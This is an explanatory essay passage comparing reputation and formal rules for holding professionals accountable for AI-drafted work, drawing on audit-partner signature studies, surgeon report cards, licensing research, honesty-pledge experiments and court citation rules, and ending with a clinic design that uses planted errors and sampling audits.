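Naming a responsible officer ensures that someone is accountable when logs can't identify the person at fault. England names solicitors and Utah names prescribers, but only the solicitors risk their professional standing for what the AI does. Naming an officer also doesn't establish who made the mistake, or whether the officer had the budget and authority to prevent it. A firm can partly address this by recording, before anything goes wrong, what the officer may change, who can overrule them and when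 they last stopped the system. If the officer has never been able to stop it, the firm should name whoever can.

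## Choosing between reputation and formal rules, and combining them

A formal rule is a written requirement with a defined penalty, set by a law, court, regulator or licensing body. A rule that makes an organisation name a responsible person also relies on that person's wish to protect their reputation. Regulators have tried this with company auditors, and economists have measured the results. Researchers have also tested published scores for surgeons, licences for home repairs and signed promises of honesty. None of this work involved AI, but it helps show which measures change how people work and which only add paperwork.

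### Naming the partner who led an audit

For financial years ending in April 2009 or later, British law has required the accounting firm partner who leads a company's audit to sign the audit report personally. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared the first year under the rule with earlier years. Unusual bookkeeping adjustments, which managers can use to make profits look better, became smaller. Fewer companies met an earnings threshold, which can be a sign of manipulated figures. Auditors expressed reservations in more of their reports and charged higher fees. The improvement broadly held up in comparisons with similar companies in the United States and other European countries.

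The American audit regulator, the PCAOB, adopted a weaker version. Since January 31, 2017, audit firms have had to name the lead partner on a separate form, which they can file up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in an official filing. The report carries only the firm's signature. The large firms had argued that naming partners in the report would expose them to more lawsuits without making them more careful.

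*What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested the American rule. Several measures of audit quality improved on the year before. The researchers then compared these changes with those at two groups of companies for which the rule changed little or nothing. The first group had already identified the partner at shareholder meetings and posted the record online. The second had received its audit reports just before the rule took effect. Compared with these groups, eight of nine quality measures showed no improvement that the researchers could attribute to the rule. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their accounts sooner. Audit fees rose about 4% relative to the first group and not detectably relative to the second.

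Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same rule. They found that audits were better and faster, and fees higher, in its first year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an earlier version of that paper compared the first year with the one before, so the estimated effect of the rule includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2017. Cunningham and colleagues' result is therefore more convincing, though it covers only the first few months and could have missed a modest effect.

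The British partners may have responded more because American partners already worked under the threat of lawsuits and regulatory inspections, while Britain does not allow American-style class-action lawsuits. The signature may also matter, since a name is harder to overlook on the report than on a form. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite a Dutch study that found no substantial change when partners there had to sign. *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* calls the overall evidence mixed. Investors may have paid little attention to the American forms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) reports that early studies found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared.

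Naming a signer probably adds the most protection when few people were watching that person before and readers see the name on the document. A lawyer already signs each brief, so another form with the same name would add little. But a doctor's reputation is newly at risk when their name appears on an AI-drafted reply that used to come from "your care team." The extra caution this encourages also costs money. Cunningham and colleagues cite a model in which named partners gather more evidence, and report more conservatively, than is best for anyone.

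### Publishing surgeons' results

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery. It added individual surgeons' rates in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about their patients that the states' databases don't record. Surgeons could therefore lower their published death rates by turning risky patients away.

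*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used the records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in the two states with trends elsewhere. It covered everyone admitted with a heart attack, because hospitals admit those patients whatever surgeons would prefer. The share who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and the whole increase was among healthier patients. Sicker patients, defined as those who had also been in hospital the year before, did worse. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 points, from 9.4%, and their repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. One version of the analysis also found more deaths among them, but another did not.

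The report cards had some benefits, since more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards left patients worse off and raised costs, at least in the short run. Counting only the patients who had surgery would have made the policy look successful, because the death rate in that group fell. Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

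Publishing each doctor's error rate with AI drafts would encourage the same behaviour in a hospital. Doctors could keep the simple prescription queries and leave the confusing messages to someone else, and their scores would improve without anyone checking more carefully.

A score can also improve work even if no customer reads it. *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, Jonathan Kolstad's 2013 study of Pennsylvania heart surgeons, separated surgeons' response to losing patients to other surgeons from their response to learning how they compared with their peers. The second response was about four times as large. A hospital could therefore show doctors their own results in private and keep much of the benefit, while giving them less reason to avoid difficult patients.

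### Licences and customer reviews

An American website for home repairs allows a direct comparison between formal licensing and reputation. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied more than a million requests on the site for jobs such as painting and renovation. Professionals bid for each job, and the customer sees their prices, star ratings and, for some, a badge confirming a licence.

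The website took about six days to verify an uploaded licence, and the delay did not depend on who had uploaded it. The researchers could therefore compare the same people just before and just after the badge appeared. The badge had no detectable effect on their chances of being hired, but a first customer review raised those chances immediately. In a separate survey of people who had bought home improvements, fewer than 1% put the licence among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

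Farronato and colleagues also compared states with strict and lenient licensing requirements. Where the rules were stricter, fewer professionals bid and prices were higher, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again. The published version (2024) adds some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes.

For work that customers can judge, this is strong evidence for relying on reputation. But customers can only review what they notice. They will mention a bad paint job, but not wiring that causes a fire five years later, and the researchers warn that their data may miss very rare and very damaging mistakes. Patients may likewise miss a harmful error in an AI-drafted medical reply, and may well give a prompt, friendly and wrong answer five stars, so good reviews are no reason to drop the licence for medical advice.

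A licence also gives a regulator something to take away from a person who has no public reputation. Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, proposes licensing AI engineers for this reason. She argues that people who could lose their livelihood stay well within the rules instead of testing how far they can go. She adds that a licensed engineer could cite professional standards when refusing to rush out an unsafe system. She answers the objection that AI has no settled standards by arguing that professions start with crude minimum standards and improve them.

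Such a licence might help where a chatbot advises the public and no professional signs off on its advice. But hundreds of people may have worked on the system, and a licensing board would have to establish which of them approved the faulty part. Sharma relies on colleagues and the public to report misconduct, and they can only report what they notice. She expects the duty to document decisions to help with proof, and that duty is probably the more useful half of the proposal.

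### Signing a promise to be honest

Many rules require people to certify that a document is true. In 2012 a team of psychologists reported that people cheated less when they signed at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. The evidence came from two laboratory experiments with 161 people and a field study of 13,488 car-insurance customers. Other papers cited the finding 345 times, and governments tried to use it.

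Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six experiments with 5,794 people in total and found no effect. One repeated the first original experiment with 1,235 people instead of 101, and all five original authors worked on it. The team also re-examined the insurance data. Before the study began, customers who signed at the bottom had driven about 75,000 miles on average, and those who signed at the top about 60,000. Random assignment would almost never produce such a gap between groups of several thousand people.

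According to *Clusterfake*, a post on Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspicious research data, someone had fabricated the insurance data. The journal article has since been retracted. Its authors had reputations to lose and had published in a leading journal, but the problem stayed hidden until researchers repeated the work and examined the raw numbers. Hundreds of other authors had cited the article, but their citations did not verify the data.

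The failed experiments compared two places for a signature, so they don't show whether signing a promise is better than signing nothing. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* tested this more directly and found a small benefit from honesty oaths. If half of a group would otherwise cheat, an effect of that size would cut the share to about 44%. However, the oath increased dishonesty in one of its experiments, and earlier studies outside the laboratory had found little benefit. These studies also concern deliberate lies, whereas lawyers who file fabricated cases have mostly failed to check that the cases exist. A promise could work differently for them, by reminding them to check when they file.

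### Court rules on AI

Judges began requiring such promises soon after the first fabricated citations appeared. In May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal district judge in northern Texas, told lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output against printed reports or a traditional database. Other judges followed with their own standing orders, which apply to every case before the judge who issues them, so a lawyer who appears before ten judges may face ten different requirements. Calvert points readers to a collection of these requirements kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

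The Fifth Circuit considered making such a certificate compulsory across the court. The proposed rule would have required lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that no generative AI had helped to prepare a document or that a human had checked the AI-generated text. The court received 13 comments, many of them arguing that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court agreed, dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead. In February 2026 Elrod wrote in *Fletcher* that the problem was "getting worse—not better".

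That doesn't prove the court made the wrong choice, any more than the rising number of cases proves that fines failed. A certificate would have forced the lawyer in *Fletcher* to either admit at the start that they had used AI or lie about it in writing. But it would not have made anyone look up the citations, so the judges would still have had to find the errors themselves.

Newer rules tend to ask about the citations.

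| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | certify that no generative AI was used, or that a human checked its text | dropped |
| Florida Supreme Court | verify that the cited authorities exist and are accurately cited | adopted in May 2026 |
| Texas | represent that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | proposed |
| State Bar of California | verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate | proposed |

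*The Florida rule is as UNC Law Library describes it, and the Texas and California proposals are as Demir describes them.*

Asking lawyers about their citations is better than asking whether they used AI. Lawyers may fear the disclosure penalty if they have to admit using AI, but they lose no standing by confirming that a case exists. The requirement also catches errors that reach the signer through someone else. Two of the lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn*, for example, could honestly have certified that they knew of no AI use, but not that they had verified the citations.

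The wording still matters, because a lawyer could read "accurately cited" to mean only that the volume and page numbers are right. Texas's proposal deals more clearly with real cases that the signer has misdescribed, because it mentions holdings, but a misunderstood holding is not obviously "fabricated".

Professional bodies have mostly issued guidance. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association says that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. This is sensible, but it leaves the decision to a signing lawyer who may think the tool never invents cases. The Sixth Circuit was firmer in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026). As Calvert reports, it held that lawyers must verify their citations and propositions whatever tools they use, and it listed six steps for doing so.

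The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for decisions they make with AI's help and should be able to explain why they followed its advice. Asking doctors for a reason when they agree with the AI is useful because they fear that only their disagreements will count against them. If a hospital asks for reasons only when a doctor overrules the AI, agreeing becomes the easier choice.

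Calvert's July 2026 survey of the new rules cites no measurement of whether they have reduced errors, and neither does the part of Elrod's opinion that explains why the Fifth Circuit dropped its proposal. Florida's rule would be a good one to test. Researchers could compare briefs from before and after May 2026, with a neighbouring state as a control, as in the test suggested for Manasco's order. They could also use courtrooms whose judges already required a certificate as another comparison group, an idea from Cunningham and colleagues. If errors fell just as much in those courtrooms, the new rule was probably not the cause.

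### What each needs from the other

A breach of a formal rule can be punished only if someone detects it, and a fault can damage a professional's reputation only if it becomes public. Often neither happens when a court motion is unopposed.

Suppose an invented case in such a motion has only a 5% chance of being discovered. As before, the tool errs in one draft in twenty, exposure costs the lawyer $20,000, and looking up the citations costs $300. The court could add a fine of $10,000 per error. It could also have its staff check the citations in one motion in five, which would raise the chance of discovery to 24% (1 − 0.95 × 0.8). The table shows the lawyer's expected loss from not checking.

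| What the court does | Expected loss from not checking |
|---|---|
| nothing (reputation alone) | $50 |
| fines any error that comes to light | $75 |
| audits one motion in five and fines errors, but keeps the results confidential | $170 |
| audits one motion in five and publishes errors, with no fine | $240 |
| audits one motion in five, publishes errors and fines them | $360 |

*Illustrative figures. Only the last row exceeds the $300 cost of looking up the citations.*

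The fine has almost no effect without the audit. The audit has more effect when the court publishes the results, because the lawyer then risks their reputation as well as the fine. An audit would cost the court $60 a motion if it cost as much as the lawyer's own check, but free citation-checking tools should make it much cheaper. Publishing the results would add almost nothing to the cost.

Publishing a sanction can also help another court apply its own rules. Calvert describes a Florida lawyer whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned in 2025 after motions cited eight cases invented by his firm's own AI platform. In May 2026 he asked a Massachusetts judge for the permission that out-of-state lawyers need to appear in a case there. The judge refused, saying the lawyer had not shown that he had learned from his mistakes. The permission requirement gave the judge a reason to check the lawyer's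 record, and he could find the sanction because the Wyoming order was public.

Reputation can also discourage conduct that no rule covers, since a client may drop a lawyer for sloppy work. Rules can restrain people who no longer care about their reputation, such as a lawyer about to retire. Neither compensates well for the other when both depend on the same person noticing the error. If a hospital with a strict policy and a strong reputation waits for patients to complain, it is relying on them to detect errors they usually cannot see.

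### A combined design for a clinic

A clinic that uses AI to draft replies to patients' messages could combine reputation with formal rules. If it has 20 doctors who each review 30 drafts a day, they review 600 drafts a day, or 12,600 in a month of 21 working days.

Each reply carries the name of the doctor who approved it and tells the patient how to query it. The British audit evidence suggests putting the name on the document itself. The clinic's software also records the name, so if a reply turns out to be wrong, the clinic can find others that the doctor approved that day.

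**A limit on approvals.** At two minutes a draft, 30 drafts take an hour. The clinic sets that hour aside, and the software stops offering the doctor drafts after the thirtieth. Without the protected hour, a limit would only move the extra messages into the doctor's evening. The clinic should set the limit by timing careful reviews, and lower it if the messages become more complicated. Such a limit would have prevented the insurance doctors from issuing refusals in bulk at 1.2 seconds each.

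**Planted errors.** The software puts a realistic mistake, such as a wrong dose or an omitted warning, into 2% of the drafts. Each doctor sees about 13 of these a month. If the doctor approves one, the software keeps it from the patient and immediately shows the doctor the mistake and a correct draft.

A doctor who approved every draft unread would be found out quickly. Within 149 drafts, or about five working days, they would have a more than 95% chance of approving at least one planted error. Planting errors also makes them more common, which should help doctors stay alert.

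The clinic needs a rule for what happens when a doctor approves a planted error. As before, two minutes of checking costs $6 of a doctor's time, and one draft in fifty contains a planted error. For a doctor who catches every error, checking is worthwhile only if the penalty for approving one is equivalent to more than $300. For a doctor who catches only 30% of errors, roughly the rate in the experiment on AI-drafted messages, the penalty would have to exceed $1,000. Better training and a checklist would probably help that doctor more than a heavier penalty. A mild but certain consequence, such as losing access to AI drafts for a month after missing more than half of the planted errors, would fit the evidence on deterrence.

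Over three months, a doctor would meet about 38 planted errors. A doctor who caught 32 of them would have a success rate of 84%, and the true rate would probably lie between 70% and 93%. This estimate is precise enough to show that the doctor is checking, but not to rank two careful doctors. The clinic should therefore show doctors their own results and not publish a ranking. It should also assign messages at random so that nobody can avoid the difficult ones.

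Each month a doctor who did not approve the replies rereads a random sample of those that went out. This audit can find real errors of kinds that nobody thought to include among the planted ones. The clinic publishes the overall result, including the number of faults found, which puts its own reputation at stake.

The planted drafts take up about 8 of the 420 hours a month that the doctors spend reviewing. The audit adds about 12 hours a month, at five minutes a reply. The clinic must also pay someone to write convincing mistakes. Doctors should face no penalty for reporting a real error that slipped through.

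### How many items to audit

If a share p of the replies is faulty, the chance that a randomly chosen reply is sound is 1 − p. The chance that all n replies in a sample are sound is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 2% of replies are faulty, an audit of 149 replies has a 95.1% chance of finding at least one fault, since 0.98^149 is about 0.049. With 148 replies the chance is 94.97%, so 149 is the smallest sample that reaches 95%.

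| Share of items that are faulty | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

*A quick approximation is 3 divided by the share of faulty items.*

An audit of 149 replies that finds no faults is good evidence that fewer than 2% are faulty. But at 12,600 replies a month, a fault rate of 1% would mean 126 faulty replies, and the audit would find none of them in more than one month in five. If it finds one fault, the true rate could be as high as just over 3%. The clinic should decide in advance what it will do if the audit finds one, two or three faults, so that it cannot explain them away afterwards.

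The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor catches only 70% of them, the sample has to grow to 213. If the auditor catches only about 30%, as the doctors did in the experiment on AI drafts, it has to grow to 498. Reviewing slowly with the patient's record open is therefore worth more than reading a larger sample quickly.

The clinic can also check the planted errors against the audit. Suppose doctors catch 80% of the planted errors and correct 100 real ones in a month. If real errors are just as easy to spot, there were about 125 in all, and the 25 that doctors missed reached patients, in 0.2% of replies. An audit of 149 replies would then usually find no faults. If it finds three, the planted errors are almost certainly easier to spot than the real ones, and the clinic should replace them with harder ones.

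A law firm can use the same design, but it produces far fewer documents, so it has to check a larger share of them. If a firm files 1,000 briefs a year and 20 are faulty, checking a sample of 138 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty brief. If it files 200 and four are faulty, it has to check 105 for the same chance. At $300 a brief, checking the citations in 105 briefs costs $31,500, and checking all 200 costs $60,000. The small firm should probably check them all, because checking every brief before it goes to court also lets the firm correct the errors.

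Software can reduce that cost. Demir found that the number of wrong citations fell by half when a language model's choice of legal authority was accepted only if a second, different kind of model agreed. The second kind of model returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, and every model in the test cost less than a dollar per 1,000 questions. However, the most cautious model wrongly rejected all the options in 26% of the questions that had a right answer, so lawyers would have to check many false alarms. A firm could let software screen every citation, have a lawyer read the cases it flags, and draw its random audit from the citations that passed. Only the audit would show how often both models make the same mistake.
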